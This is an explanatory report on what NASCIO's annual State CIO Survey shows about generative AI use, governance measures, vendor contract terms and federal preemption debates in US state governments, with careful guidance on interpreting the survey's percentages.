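# What the NASCIO State CIO Survey reports about AI adoption and governance in US state governments

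## What is the NASCIO State CIO Survey, and how should its figures be read?

The NASCIO State CIO Survey is an annual questionnaire that the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) sends to the chief information officers (CIOs) of US states and territories. A state CIO leads the state's central technology agency, which NASCIO calls the CIO organization. Since 2023 the survey has covered generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. The results give a rough yearly count of how many state governments try these tools, write rules for them and pay for them.

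NASCIO was founded in 1969. Its members are CIOs and other technology executives and managers from the states, the territories and the District of Columbia. It holds conferences, publishes research and represents its members' interests in Washington. On its page for the *State CIO Survey*, NASCIO says that it uses the findings in its own research, publications and programming, and that they show current practice in state technology leadership.

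### Why the CIO's office is the place to count

Most state CIO organizations supply services to other agencies and charge for them. According to NASCIO's *The 2023 State CIO Survey* (2023), 90 percent of CIOs drew at least part of their revenue from billing other agencies, and 96 percent expected to set strategic direction and policy for those agencies over the following three years. The organizations' budgets vary widely. The average was $271 million, well above the median of $132 million, because a few very large states pull the average up.

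State CIOs are more likely to serve executive agencies than the courts or the legislature. In NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), all the CIOs who answered provided services to the state police and 90 percent to the transportation commissioner, but only 60 percent served the courts and 52 percent the legislature. Seventy-two percent also said that the CIO organization approves every agency purchase of cloud services.

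State employees mostly get AI as software, often as a cloud service, so it tends to pass through the state CIO's office. That office also shapes who is in charge of AI. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) cites a separate NASCIO survey of the officials who direct their states' use of AI, which found that most of their posts are based on a directive from the CIO rather than a law or a governor's order.

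However, CIOs do not know about all the technology their state uses, so their answers may leave out, for example, an AI feature in a product that one department bought for itself. Only 72 percent of CIOs approve all cloud purchases, and in states with a federated structure, where agencies run much of their own technology, CIOs told NASCIO that agencies choose their own online software. In 2023, CIOs ranked "shadow IT", technology that agencies use without central approval, second among their cybersecurity risks, after ransomware.

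### History and authorship

The first edition appeared in 2010, and the 2025 edition was the sixteenth. NASCIO had outside partners for some years. NASCIO's *2012 State CIO Survey* (2012) carries the name of Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm with a public-sector practice. Grant Thornton and the technology trade association CompTIA issued at least one edition jointly with NASCIO, according to i360Gov's undated *Tricky terrain faced by state chief information officers highlighted in new report*. Robinson and Ward (2024), NASCIO's executive director and deputy executive director, were the 2024 edition's primary authors, and the 2025 edition credits only NASCIO staff. Grant Thornton's involvement therefore ended sometime between the 2012 and 2025 editions.

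NASCIO, the respondents' own association, writes, runs and interprets the survey, and it has views on many of the things it measures. For example, it recommends that every state hire a coordinator for digital accessibility. In 2025 it asked CIOs whether they had one, and it wrote in the same publication that states must fund the work. This doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it is a reason to take the numbers from the charts and to be more careful with how the report describes them.

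### How NASCIO gathers the answers

NASCIO collects answers in summer and publishes them in autumn. It released the 2025 edition on October 13, 2025, according to its press release, *State CIOs Navigate Through Uncertainty* (2025). A figure labeled 2025 therefore describes the middle of that year, which matters because AI changes within months.

| Edition | Respondents | Who they were | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
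| 2023 | 49 | 47 states, the District of Columbia, the US Virgin Islands | 8 |
| 2024 | 49 | CIOs, a few of whom also gave interviews | 9 |
| 2025 | 51 | 49 states, American Samoa, the US Virgin Islands | 8 |

The figures for 2024 come from NASCIO's *The 2024 State CIO Survey* (2024). Louisiana was the only state absent in 2025. The 49 respondents in 2023 were 47 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. The participant list in the 2023 edition lacks Alaska, New Mexico and South Carolina, but Route Fifty's *State CIOs look ahead to a collaborative, automated future* (2023) counted 49 states and named South Carolina as the only one missing. NASCIO itself often writes "states" where it means respondents.

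NASCIO's executive director discussed the 2026 findings with three state CIOs in San Diego on September 28, 2026, according to a photo caption in Levinson's *How state CIOs are impacting the data center conversation* (2026). StateScoop quotes from the 2026 edition but does not give the number of respondents.

The survey's subjects change from year to year. In 2025 they were leadership, digital accessibility, generative AI, modernization funding, cloud services, data governance, cooperation with local government, and service delivery. Only cloud services and data management had their own sections in both 2023 and 2025. The 2023 survey had 47 questions and covered AI as part of a short section on emerging technology.

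Some questions allow only one answer, so their percentages add up to about 100. Others let the CIO select every option that applies. When NASCIO asked in 2025 where states had written down their accessibility requirements, the percentages for the options were 70, 42, 40, 36, 12, 4 and 4. These total 208, so the average respondent selected about two options. Because a state can be counted under more than one option, adding two of these percentages does not show how many states did at least one of the two.

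The survey also includes open questions, which CIOs answer in their own words. NASCIO summarizes the answers with phrases such as "a few states" or "a number of states" and prints some quotations without names. Any count it gives for these answers is a minimum. In 2025, for example, seventeen respondents said they were off the mainframe (the large central computer on which many older government systems run) or soon would be, but others may have been in the same position and not mentioned it.

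Each edition ends with a list of the officials who took part, but NASCIO publishes their answers only in aggregate. Readers can't tell which states chose a given answer or compare a state's answer with the policies on its website.

### Turning percentages into states

With 51 respondents, one CIO is worth 1/51, or 1.96 percent. A difference of 2 points in a NASCIO chart is one official.

A question on web accessibility makes a good example. The US Department of Justice had set an April 2026 deadline for making state websites and mobile apps accessible to people with disabilities, and NASCIO asked how far each state had got with its plan. The chart gives 2 percent for "fully implemented", and NASCIO notes in the text that this was one state. The other answers convert the same way:

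- in progress, 52 percent: 26 respondents
- under development, 34 percent: 17
- fully developed but not yet implemented, 6 percent: 3
- unsure, 4 percent: 2
- no plan, 2 percent: 1

With the one state that had finished, that makes 50. One of the 51 evidently skipped the question.

NASCIO does not print the number of answers to each question, but a reader can often work it out from the percentages. If exactly 50 people answer, each answer adds 2 percentage points, so every percentage is even. The percentages in the 2025 accessibility section are all even, which fits 50 answers. The charts on generative AI contain odd percentages and fit 51 answers, while the list of services that CIO organizations offer to local governments is consistent only with 47. For most purposes, half the percentage gives the number of governments, give or take one.

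The uncertainty in these figures comes from what the CIOs know, how they interpret the question, and who holds the job at the time. A margin of error would not help here, because it measures chance variation from random sampling, and this survey includes nearly every state.

### What one answer stands for

CIOs report on work they are responsible for, and NASCIO does not audit their answers. The survey records the same answer for a state whose "adopted" policy is a detailed, enforced standard as for one whose policy is a two-page memo.

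The CIO also has to give one answer for a whole state government. When NASCIO asked in 2025 how mature each state's data governance was, a tenth of respondents chose "other". One explained that the state was mature at the enterprise level, meaning across the government as a whole, but in the beginning stages at the agency level. Another called the picture "hit and miss by agency." Most of the other CIOs presumably faced the same unevenness but chose one of the listed maturity levels.

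The survey counts each respondent equally, so Wyoming and American Samoa each have the same weight as California. A finding that half of the states do something could therefore cover most of the country's state employees or a small minority of them, and the published results don't show which.

### Comparing one year with another

Forty-seven governments took part in both the 2023 and 2025 surveys. Louisiana and the District of Columbia took part in 2023 but not 2025, and Alaska, New Mexico, South Carolina and American Samoa took part in 2025 but not 2023. Even if each of the 47 had given the same answers both times, these changes in participation could have moved a percentage by up to about 8 points.

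The people taking part changed more between the 2023 and 2025 surveys than the governments did. NASCIO put the median tenure of a state CIO in 2025 at just above two years, and counted 12 changes of CIO in 2024 and nine more in 2025 by publication. The 2025 participant list has a different name from the 2023 list for 17 of the 47 governments. Jeff Clines is on both lists, for South Dakota in 2023 and Wyoming in 2025. Some of those listed were acting, interim or former CIOs. A new CIO may judge the same program more harshly than the predecessor who built it, or may not know its history.

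The cloud questions give a rough idea of how much this matters. In 2023, 83 percent of respondents said their state had finished moving its collaboration platforms to the cloud, compared with 75 percent in 2025. States don't usually reverse finished migrations, though a few may have started new ones. Much of the 8-point fall is probably noise, either because different people responded or because the same people interpreted "done" more strictly.

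The survey's wording also changes from year to year. NASCIO explained in 2023 that it could no longer offer the same list of emerging technologies as in 2018 or 2021 because new ones had appeared. That is reasonable, but it means the 2023 answers can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Small differences in an answer option can matter too. In 2023, 90 percent of CIOs said they offered cybersecurity staff "hybrid or remote work", while in a 2022 study only 25 percent of state security chiefs reported fully remote work.

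The survey shows no measurable change in the share of CIOs who called their data governance mature between 2023 and 2025, although NASCIO wrote of "growth on the maturity scale". In 2023, 27 percent of respondents (13 CIOs) called their governance mature. In 2025, when the question had a new "very mature" option, 20 percent chose "mature" and 4 percent "very mature", a total of 24 percent (12 CIOs).

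### What the survey is good for

These weaknesses make the survey less precise, but its coverage is hard to match. In 2025, 49 of the 50 states took part, so there is little risk that only enthusiasts replied. StateScoop (2018) reported that 50 state members, including CIOs and deputy CIOs, responded that year, whereas perhaps a dozen states typically stayed out of earlier editions.

NASCIO also repeats some questions, and large changes in the answers are informative. NASCIO's *2014 State CIO Survey* (2014) found that the share of states outsourcing some applications and services had risen from 42 to 81 percent in four years. The share with a plan for responding to a major cyber disruption rose from 61 percent in 2019 to 66 percent in 2020 and 80 percent in 2023. Turnover among respondents, or respondents reading the question differently, could not plausibly explain a rise of 39 points, and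 there would have to be a lot of either to explain a rise of 19. The same reasoning applies to the generative AI measures that NASCIO asked about in both 2024 and 2025. A change of 20 points or more almost certainly reflects a real change in the states, while a change of 4 points amounts to only two respondents.

### The Top Ten is a different exercise

NASCIO also publishes a yearly list of state CIOs' top ten priorities for the coming year. *2026 State CIO Top 10 Priorities* (2025) ranks AI first and cybersecurity second. This was a change, since NASCIO wrote in 2023 that cybersecurity had been the CIOs' top priority for ten years running. A separate ranking of technologies and tools for 2026 also puts AI first.

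The Top Ten ranks concerns and does not count what states have done, but it is easily confused with the State CIO Survey. WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, calls the Top Ten an annual survey of state technology leaders, and StateScoop mentions AI's first place in the same paragraph as results from the State CIO Survey. The top entry, AI, is also very broad. It covers generative AI, machine learning and agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools), and NASCIO's *State CIO Top Ten Priorities* page lists governance, security, privacy, workforce skills and data quality under the same heading.

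A CIO might rank AI first because the state is already doing a lot with it, or because the state has barely begun and the governor is asking about it. Items on the list are also not always funded. Digital accessibility was tenth on the list for 2025, and that summer 54 percent of CIOs told NASCIO that their organization had no funding for it.

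## How widely do state governments report using generative AI?

NASCIO first asked state CIOs about generative AI in the summer of 2023, and its questions were about their expectations for the technology. In the first of two AI questions in the emerging-technology section of NASCIO's 2023 report, CIOs chose the one emerging technology they thought would have the most impact over the next three to five years. Fifty-three percent, or 26 of 49, chose generative AI. Another 20 percent chose other kinds of AI and machine learning, and 8 percent chose robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive clerical steps. NASCIO suspected that automation scored low because many states already had it and no longer thought of it as emerging.

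The second question was which business processes would benefit most from AI of any kind. Each CIO could name three, and they ranked digital services for citizens first, followed by cybersecurity and fraud prevention. CIOs gave the same three answers in a 2019 study by NASCIO, IBM and the Center for Digital Government, but with cybersecurity first and citizen services third.

The closest figure to a measure of actual generative AI use is in the cybersecurity section of the 2023 report, where 51 percent of CIOs said their state used analytical tools, AI, machine learning or something similar to manage its cybersecurity program, up from 41 percent in 2020. That answer covers far more than generative AI. Among states that had banned some foreign-made technology, 5 percent, apparently two states, had banned generative AI.

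### Daily use in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, NASCIO asked whether employees in the CIO's own organization used generative AI tools in their daily work.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 53% (26 CIOs) | 82% (42 CIOs) |
| No | 29% (14) | 16% (8) |
| Other | 12% (6) | not in the chart |
| Don't know or unsure | 6% (3) | 2% (1) |

The 53 percent for 2024 coincidentally matches the share of respondents who in 2023 expected generative AI to have the most impact, but the two figures don't belong in one series.

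The share answering yes rose by 29 points, too much to attribute to a change of respondents. But the two charts have different answer options, which may exaggerate the rise. According to StateScoop's *Just half of state CIOs say employees use generative AI in daily*, the "other" answers in 2024 included CIOs whose employees used the technology in limited ways. In 2025 a CIO in that position probably had to choose between yes and no. If all six CIOs who answered "other" in 2024 had said yes, the share that year would have been 65 percent and the rise 17 points. There is little doubt that reported use rose, because the number of CIOs who answered no also fell, from 14 to 8.

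In a separate report that combined the survey answers with interviews with 11 CIOs, NASCIO wrote that the 2024 figure of 53 percent "doesn't seem plausible" when the tools were so easy to get. According to StateScoop, NASCIO attributed much of the discrepancy to states that prohibited generative AI websites or tools. Some CIOs in those states knew that employees were using them anyway, on personal devices or through other workarounds. One CIO whose agency had blocked most free tools said other employees were certainly using generative AI inside products the agency had already bought.

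That CIO could answer a yes-or-no question about daily use with "no," based on what the agency permits, or "yes," based on what its employees do. Some of the rise between 2024 and 2025 may therefore come from CIOs permitting or acknowledging use that was already happening. NASCIO partly interpreted the result this way in 2025, calling it a big leap in the CIO organization's "willingness" to allow generative AI and an acknowledgment that anyone who wants the technology can get it, "sanctioned or otherwise."

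Another question from 2024 suggests that some use was already very common. NASCIO asked what types of generative AI tools the state's executive branch used, and CIOs could select several:

- free online tools: 65 percent
- commercial off-the-shelf products: 59 percent
- custom tools from an outside developer or vendor: 35 percent
- tools developed in-house: 16 percent
- no generative AI tools: 8 percent
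- don't know: 6 percent

Four CIOs said that their executive branch used no such tools, and three didn't know. The other 42 of 49, or 86 percent, reported generative AI in use somewhere in the executive branch, a year before the 82 percent result. The earlier question was much broader, covering any amount of use across the whole executive branch, but few state governments were new to generative AI in 2025. The growth that year was in regular, acknowledged use inside the central technology agency.

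Much of the early use reported in 2024 was informal. Free online tools were the most common type, and one CIO said employees used public tools "in a basic fashion" and without any sensitive information.

StateScoop's article gives no 2026 figures for daily use, pilots, proofs of concept or sandboxes. The two results it gives from the 2026 edition are about governance frameworks and AI's rank as the CIOs' top technology priority. NASCIO's 2026 report itself may have usage figures newer than the summer of 2025.

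### What the 82 percent counts

The 82 percent is the share of CIOs who answered yes about their own organization, not the share of employees who use generative AI. The question set no minimum number of users, so a CIO with 200 employees could answer yes whether 15 of them used a chatbot every day or all of them did. The organizations also differ greatly in size. In 2023, NASCIO found that a quarter had 101 to 299 employees and 22 percent had 1,000 or more.

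The figure also leaves out most state employees, because the survey question covered only the central technology agency. New York's state government employs more than 100,000 people, according to StateScoop. Technology agency staff probably adopt new software sooner than most, so daily use in a typical prison, highway or tax department may well be lower.

Journalists have misread the question in both years. StateScoop reported in 2025 that employees in 82 percent of state government offices used generative AI, but the CIOs were answering only for 42 technology agencies. Government Technology's *How Are States Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* made a different mistake with the 2024 figure, reporting that 53 percent of employees within any CIO organization used the tools.

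NASCIO's chart of the 2025 responses shows the label "Executive Branch" and the figure 67 percent next to the answers for yes, no and unsure. Those three answers already add up to 100 percent, and the accompanying text does not explain the extra figure. Without an explanation from NASCIO, the 67 percent is not reliable enough to quote as a finding about executive branch agencies.

Many staff may be reluctant to use generative AI even where the CIO reports that the state uses it. One CIO told NASCIO in 2025, "We are seeing a surprising push back against AI", and said this was more common than willingness and interest in using it. This is one official's impression, but it fits what Jason Snyder, the CIO of Massachusetts, said in the StateScoop interviews a year earlier. He described a fear of change and said that people often had not realized AI could help with a particular task. Other CIOs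 interviewed in 2024 mentioned reliability, trust and high costs.

### What states use it for

Most of the uses that CIOs describe are internal. In 2024 NASCIO ranked the business processes in which states were already using generative AI separately from those in which they were piloting it:

| Rank | In use | Piloting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meeting assistants and transcription | Document generation and management |
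| 2 | Cybersecurity operations | Data analytics |
| 3 | Document generation and management | Meeting assistants and transcription |
| 4 | Software code generation | Software code generation |

NASCIO gave no percentages for these items, so the number of states reporting each one is unknown. Three of the four items appear in both columns, so some states were still testing tools that others were already using.

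The CIOs reported a longer list of uses to NASCIO in 2025. They said state employees used generative AI to draft, review and summarize policy documents, legislation and contracts, to translate text and to check material for accessibility. Employees also used it to help track bills, analyze budgets, train new staff and run help desks. Technical staff used it to write and review code, create test data and analyze cybersecurity events. Route Fifty's *Generative AI’s state government use ticks up* (2025) put the total at more than 100 uses, an average of about two for each of the 51 respondents.

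States have been slower to use AI in public services, even though CIOs named these in 2023 as the area with the most to gain from it. One likely reason is that an employee can correct a bad draft before anyone else sees it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer about unemployment benefits goes straight to the person asking. In 2024 only 15 percent of CIOs told NASCIO they had deployed automation and AI to find out what users of digital services need, down from 20 percent in 2022. In 2025 NASCIO wrote that states were "starting to look to" generative AI for external uses. Its examples were chatbots and virtual assistants that answer questions about licenses, permits, unemployment and benefits, and tools that make call centers more efficient.

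Three months later, NASCIO's executive director gave a more confident account in *State of the States 2026*, a slide presentation that cites the same survey. Robinson (2026) listed chatbots and virtual assistants first among the five most common uses and called them "widely deployed", both in public-facing services such as licensing, unemployment and benefits and in internal support such as IT help desks and human resources. In the survey report, states were only starting to look to the public-facing uses. Neither the slides nor the report gives the number of states that had a public chatbot running, so the report's more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

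NASCIO also asked in 2025 whether CIOs were using generative AI to buy technology. Those who explained how they used it most often mentioned drafting and reviewing documents, such as requests for proposals (invitations for vendors to bid), lists of requirements and contract language. Some were using it to analyze vendors' bids and performance, which needs more care than drafting because a mistake could affect which company wins a contract. One state expected a product it was just starting to use to speed up contracting and reduce errors. "A number of states" reported no use of generative AI in technology procurement.

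Agentic AI was at an earlier stage. NASCIO wrote in 2025 that states were starting to consider it, and Robinson listed "piloting agentic AI" among the trends of January 2026. Neither said how many states were involved.

### Pilots, proofs of concept and sandboxes

The 2025 survey also asked which generative AI activities were in place in each state. NASCIO reports that 90 percent of CIOs (46 of 51) selected pilot projects, 86 percent (44) selected proofs of concept, and 51 percent (26) selected a sandbox. The other two options were employee training and dedicated funding. At least 39 states and territories therefore reported both pilots and proofs of concept, and at least 20 reported pilots but no sandbox.

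A proof of concept is a small test of whether a tool can do a job at all. For example, a technical team might give a model fifty old permit applications and check whether it picks out the right details. If it does, the idea is feasible, but the state still has to find out what the tool would cost to run, how it would handle unusual applications and whether the permit office would want it.

A pilot is a trial in real work, limited to certain people or a certain period. For example, one permit office might use the tool on incoming applications for three months. The state learns much more from a pilot than from a test on old files, because employees depend on the results and find problems the test would miss. But a pilot can also end without leading to a permanent service. NASCIO did not publish how many pilots each state was running, how many had failed or how many had become permanent, so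 a state with one pilot counts the same as a state with forty.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which staff can test tools without using live systems or data. Having one shows that a state has provided for safe testing, but not how much testing its staff do. A state without one may see less need for it because the state buys only finished products.

The 2025 question had no option for a tool in general use, so the answers can't show how many states had moved beyond trials. The 2024 report has no comparable figure for pilots, so the 90 percent is a baseline and not evidence of growth. NASCIO first writes that most states are trying generative AI with "low-risk approaches", and on the next page that the technology is becoming "embedded across core government functions". The survey results support the first description better.

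Some tools have moved past the trial stage. Robinson included a chart of AI solutions in regular operation across fields from agriculture and tourism to transportation and human services. The chart covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many of these solutions were generative.

The *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) from Code for America, a nonprofit that works with governments on their digital services, divides a state's progress with AI into readiness, piloting, implementation and impact. Pilots, proofs of concept and sandboxes come before implementation, which the assessment describes as the stage that "delivers results." According to the assessment, states do not pass through the stages in a fixed order, and a state with established governance may still be early in building the capacity to use AI.

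The two organizations also looked at different kinds of use. Code for America focused on benefits delivery and similar uses when it judged experimentation and deployment. NASCIO asked about daily use by technology agency staff, and most of the uses its respondents described were office and technical work. A state could have nearly everyone in its technology agency using a writing assistant but no generative AI in the system that handles food assistance applications.

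## What rules have states set for their agencies and for AI vendors?

In 2025, 88 percent of state CIOs said their state had guardrails for the responsible use of generative AI, but only 41 percent said it had AI terms for its contracts with vendors. Both figures come from a survey question, asked since 2024, in which CIOs select from a list every governance measure their state has implemented. NASCIO published the 2025 results in full, but its 2024 survey report gave only the four most common measures. *Generating Opportunity* (2024), NASCIO's separate report on generative AI, gives the other five. For 2026, StateScoop reports a figure for only one measure on the list, governance frameworks.

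| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible use, flexible guardrails, security, ethics | 67% | 88% | – |
| Inventory of AI uses and applications | 61% | 84% | – |
| Advisory committees and task forces | 78% | 82% | – |
| Enterprise policies and procedures on development and use | 72% | 76% | – |
| Governance framework | not listed | 65% | 78% |
| Data governance | 24% | 53% | – |
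| Procurement terms and contract provisions | 28% | 41% | – |
| Disclosure by software providers | 24% | 41% | – |
| Transparency and accountability | 35% | 41% | – |
| Impact on operations and workforce | 22% | 27% | – |

NASCIO wrote in 2025 that every measure had a higher adoption rate than a year earlier. That is true of the nine measures reported in both years. NASCIO did not report a 2024 figure for the governance framework, so its 2025 adoption rate of 65 percent cannot be compared with the year before.

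Data governance rose by 29 points, inventories by 23 and guardrails by 21, increases too large to be noise. Vendor disclosure rose by 17 points and procurement terms by 13, so both probably grew, though by how much is uncertain. Committees and enterprise policies each rose by 4 points, and transparency and workforce impact by only slightly more, so those four may not have changed at all.

The data governance figures for 2024 and 2025 may not be comparable, because the 2025 chart specifies what the label covers (data sources, data quality, bias and privacy) and the 2024 list does not. If the questionnaire changed in the same way, a CIO whose state had only privacy rules may have been more likely to select data governance in 2025.

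The 2024 percentages are consistent with 46 answers, so three of that year's 49 respondents apparently skipped the question. If they skipped it because their states had taken none of these measures, the true share with a committee in 2024 was 73 percent, and the increase was 9 points. Based on the published percentages, the average respondent selected about four of the nine measures in 2024 and a little over five of the same nine in 2025.

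### What the measures do in practice

Guardrails for responsible use specify which AI tools employees may use and what information they may enter. They were an obvious early step because employees were already using AI without permission. Utah's CIO, Alan Fuller, told NASCIO in 2024 that 60 to 70 percent of employees were using free tools and that the state was trying to establish what was appropriate.

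Enterprise policies apply across the executive branch and add procedures, such as specifying who must approve a new use. Some CIOs approve agencies' uses case by case. The policies also have to settle questions that older rules did not anticipate. For example, CIOs interviewed in 2024 were unsure how to treat the records that generative AI creates, including prompts, drafts and meeting transcripts, which the public may have a right to see.

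Virginia's framework for the proper use of AI consists of Executive Order 30 and the AI policies and standards associated with it, according to a report by EY, the accounting and consulting firm, on a survey it ran with NASCIO. In the same report, Virginia's CIO, Robert Osmond, stressed that the data underlying AI must be accurate and that the results need thorough testing. A CIO could reasonably count a set of documents like Virginia's as guardrails, enterprise policies, data governance and a governance framework, so a state that reports six measures may not have done six separate pieces of work.

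An inventory is a list of the AI applications and uses in a state's agencies. Without one, a CIO can't tell which systems a new rule affects, or which agencies to call when a product turns out to have a flaw. In May 2024, the National Association of State Technology Directors (NASTD), whose members carry out the CIOs' directives, surveyed the central technology authorities of all 50 states. McCullough's *Where Are States Using AI?* lists eight states that did not respond and reports that 67 percent of respondents had completed an inventory. That is 28 of 42 states, and NASCIO's 61 percent is also 28 governments. NASCIO's wording is looser, however, because it includes "documenting uses", which a state could be doing without having finished a list.

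Advisory committees and task forces bring together people from different agencies, often before a state has written any rules. They were the most common measure in 2024 but fell to third in 2025, behind guardrails and inventories. Many states may have started with a committee and then acted on its advice, which would explain the change. The survey does not cover whether these committees can stop projects or only advise.

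Data governance covers where an AI system's data comes from, how accurate it is and who may see it. Texas CIO Amanda Crawford told NASCIO in 2024 that data quality had "always been pushed to the side" and that a lot of data needed cleaning up. In 2025, 53 percent of CIOs reported having data governance for generative AI, but only 24 percent called their state's overall data governance mature.

NASCIO doesn't say whether "transparency and accountability" includes a notice on a chatbot, a public list of AI systems or a named official responsible for each one. Crawford said that states "must over share" because of how the public might see their use of AI. The least common measure, on operations and the workforce, presumably covers assessments of how AI will change employees' jobs.

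### What counts as a governance framework

The share of CIOs reporting a governance framework rose from 65 percent in 2025 (33 of 51 respondents) to 78 percent in 2026 (about 40, if a similar number responded). Part of the increase could be due to a change in which CIOs responded.

CIOs seem to distinguish having a "framework" from having rules. In 2025, at least six CIOs who reported enterprise policies did not report a framework, nor did at least 12 who reported guardrails. NASCIO's survey does not define the term, but its advice to states in *Generating Opportunity* gives some idea of what NASCIO means by it. That paper recommended guardrails to protect privacy, a scale for managing uses from low to high risk, and regular testing and oversight.

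It also suggested starting with the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework, released in 2023, gives guidance on identifying and managing risks such as inaccuracy, bias and weak privacy or security. StateScoop reports that about 75 percent of respondents to NASCIO's 2026 survey of state AI officers used it, more than used any other framework.

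A state could "adopt" the NIST framework by sending agencies a memo telling them to follow it, or by setting up a board that reviews each proposed use, assigns it a risk level and rejects those it considers unsafe. The survey counts both as adoption, though only the board could stop a bad project.

Some evidence suggests that many states have done more than issue a memo. In the survey of AI officers, 83 percent said their state had a process for agencies to submit proposed AI uses for review, although just over half said they could enforce compliance with AI policies. Ninety-seven percent said their state had AI policies or guidance, compared with the 76 percent of CIOs who reported enterprise policies a year earlier. Much of that gap may arise because the AI officer survey also counted guidance, which is less demanding than a policy, and covered only 33 states and territories, which had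 someone in charge of AI to answer it.

### Vendors and contracts

States relied heavily on outside technology companies long before generative AI. By 2014, 81 percent outsourced some applications and services, and CIOs that year stressed to NASCIO the need for strong procurement and vendor management. Two years later, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016), the survey found that two-thirds of states outsourced at least some infrastructure operations. Almost two-thirds used managed services, in which a vendor runs a system on the state's behalf, for some or all of their technology operations. The 2014 and 2016 outsourcing figures are not directly comparable because the first covers applications and services and the second covers infrastructure.

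By 2024, NASCIO described a continuing shift from software that states develop themselves to cloud services that they buy. It noted that states now had to write their technical standards into contracts instead of applying them through their own development projects. AI has followed the same course, and far more CIOs in 2024 reported commercial products than tools developed in-house.

States can therefore use contracts to set conditions on much of the AI their agencies use. A contract might forbid a vendor to train models on state data, require notice before the vendor adds an AI feature, or specify who pays when the system makes a costly mistake. Master contracts are an efficient way to apply such terms because the state negotiates once and agencies then place orders. In 2024, 96 percent of CIOs said their state used master contracts, and 85 percent reported cooperative agreements, which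 let governments buy together. A good AI clause in a master contract can cover many purchases, so an older contract that lacks one can leave many uncovered.

Some AI comes as a new feature in a product the state already has. The state may not know about the feature unless the vendor has to disclose it, and in 2024 NASCIO advised states to ask vendors to disclose AI in their products and services. Free online tools are harder to control through disclosure requirements, because an employee who signs up for one normally accepts the company's standard terms without any negotiation by the state.

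It is also somewhat unclear which purchases the rules cover. When NASCIO asked CIOs in 2024 how they defined a technology procurement, one answered, "No formal definition exists. We know it when we see it." An AI clause written for technology contracts might not cover a consulting or staffing contract in which the vendor uses AI to do the work.

In 2025, 21 of the 51 respondents reported procurement terms for generative AI, and 21 reported requiring disclosure by software providers. These groups may overlap, so between 21 and 42 respondents reported at least one of the two measures. At least three states were also adding AI-specific clauses to contracts, which they mentioned in answer to a different question about using generative AI in procurement.

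The share was lower in NASTD's 2025 survey, where 27 percent of state technology directors had established preferred AI contract language, up 18 points, and 62 percent were still considering it. "Preferred language" suggests standard wording for a state's contracts generally, whereas a CIO could report "contract provisions" after negotiating them for a single product. Both surveys show growth, but most states in each had yet to take this step. NASCIO's 12 considerations for state AI roadmaps, published in December 2023, included guidelines for acquiring AI.

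In the 2025 survey, 92 percent of CIOs said they used contract terms to make vendors comply with digital accessibility standards, more than twice the share with AI terms. A federal rule set a deadline for accessibility and a standard that applied to vendors' products, but each state had to decide what to require for AI. A CIO can also issue guardrails for employees as an internal document, while contract terms usually involve lawyers, procurement officials and a vendor who may refuse them.

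The accessibility answers also show that states with a contract requirement do not necessarily check whether vendors comply. Only 22 percent of CIOs used regular audits to do so. NASCIO did not ask the equivalent question about AI, so the 41 percent would include a state that has a strict AI clause but does not enforce it.

Some of NASCIO's procurement advice would loosen the terms states set for vendors. Since 2016 it has urged states to remove unlimited liability clauses, make their terms more flexible and stop requiring performance bonds (financial guarantees that a vendor will complete the work). In 2024 it complained that many states had yet to follow these recommendations. A state could follow them and still require vendors to disclose AI, but it would have to decide how much of the risk from a faulty AI system to leave with the vendor. StateScoop reported in November 2026 that California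 had expanded its oversight of AI vendors and was advancing plans for independent safety audits.

NASCIO's AI questions in 2024 and 2025 did not cover which companies provided the tools, how much of a state's AI came from any one of them or how hard it would be to switch. StateScoop reports no findings on these points from the 2026 edition. Dependence on particular suppliers matters for budgets as well as control. Some CIOs interviewed in 2024 expected prices to rise because many AI companies were selling at a loss. Connecticut's CIO, Mark Raymond, asked whether states "really understand the long-term costs of these tools".

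### What CIOs want from federal law

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. NASCIO asked CIOs what they would support or oppose in a comprehensive federal AI bill that included states, and summarized their answers without giving numbers. It found "broad support" for:

- national baselines on transparency, data privacy, algorithmic accountability, security and bias prevention, with states free to go further
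- federal money for AI innovation, training, modern infrastructure, and privacy and security work
- consistent procurement language, security requirements and interoperability standards (rules that let different systems work together)

CIOs opposed moratoriums and preemption, in which federal law overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. They also opposed mandates that were too rigid or too slow to keep up with the technology. Opposing these is compatible with supporting a baseline, because a baseline sets a minimum and leaves states free to require more, which preemption can prevent. Consistent procurement language would help with the contract problem in particular, because states would not each have to draft an AI clause and vendors would find it harder to reject wording that every state used.

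The dispute over federal preemption continued into 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against state AI regulations he considered "cumbersome," and the next month NASCIO's executive director, Doug Robinson, said that limiting preemption was "top of mind" for the organization, according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026). NASCIO's *2026 Federal Advocacy Priorities* (2026) argued that states had written their policies without waiting for the federal government and had consulted citizen groups, elected officials and industry.

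In an August 31 letter, NASCIO asked congressional leaders to preserve state authority over AI, one of its three requests, as Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*. NASCIO (2026) called preemption and moratoria "deeply misaligned" with state governments' interests and residents' needs, and described states' AI policies as "thoughtful" and "stakeholder-driven". The survey supports the claim that most states have policies, but it does not measure their quality or record whom the states consulted. In November a bipartisan council of governors issued its own recommendations on AI, including clearer state and federal roles, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

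Federal preemption might not affect many of the rules in NASCIO's survey, because most of them govern a state's own employees and agencies, while much of the dispute over preemption is about state laws that regulate private companies. The White House's proposed legislative framework would preempt conflicting state AI laws but preserve some state authority, including over state governments' own uses of AI, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Under such a law, a state could presumably keep its guardrails, inventory and review process. Contract terms are less certain, because they govern a state's own purchases but also place obligations on private AI companies. Whether a state could keep them would depend on how Congress worded the exception.

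## Do states have the staff, training, money and authority to govern AI?

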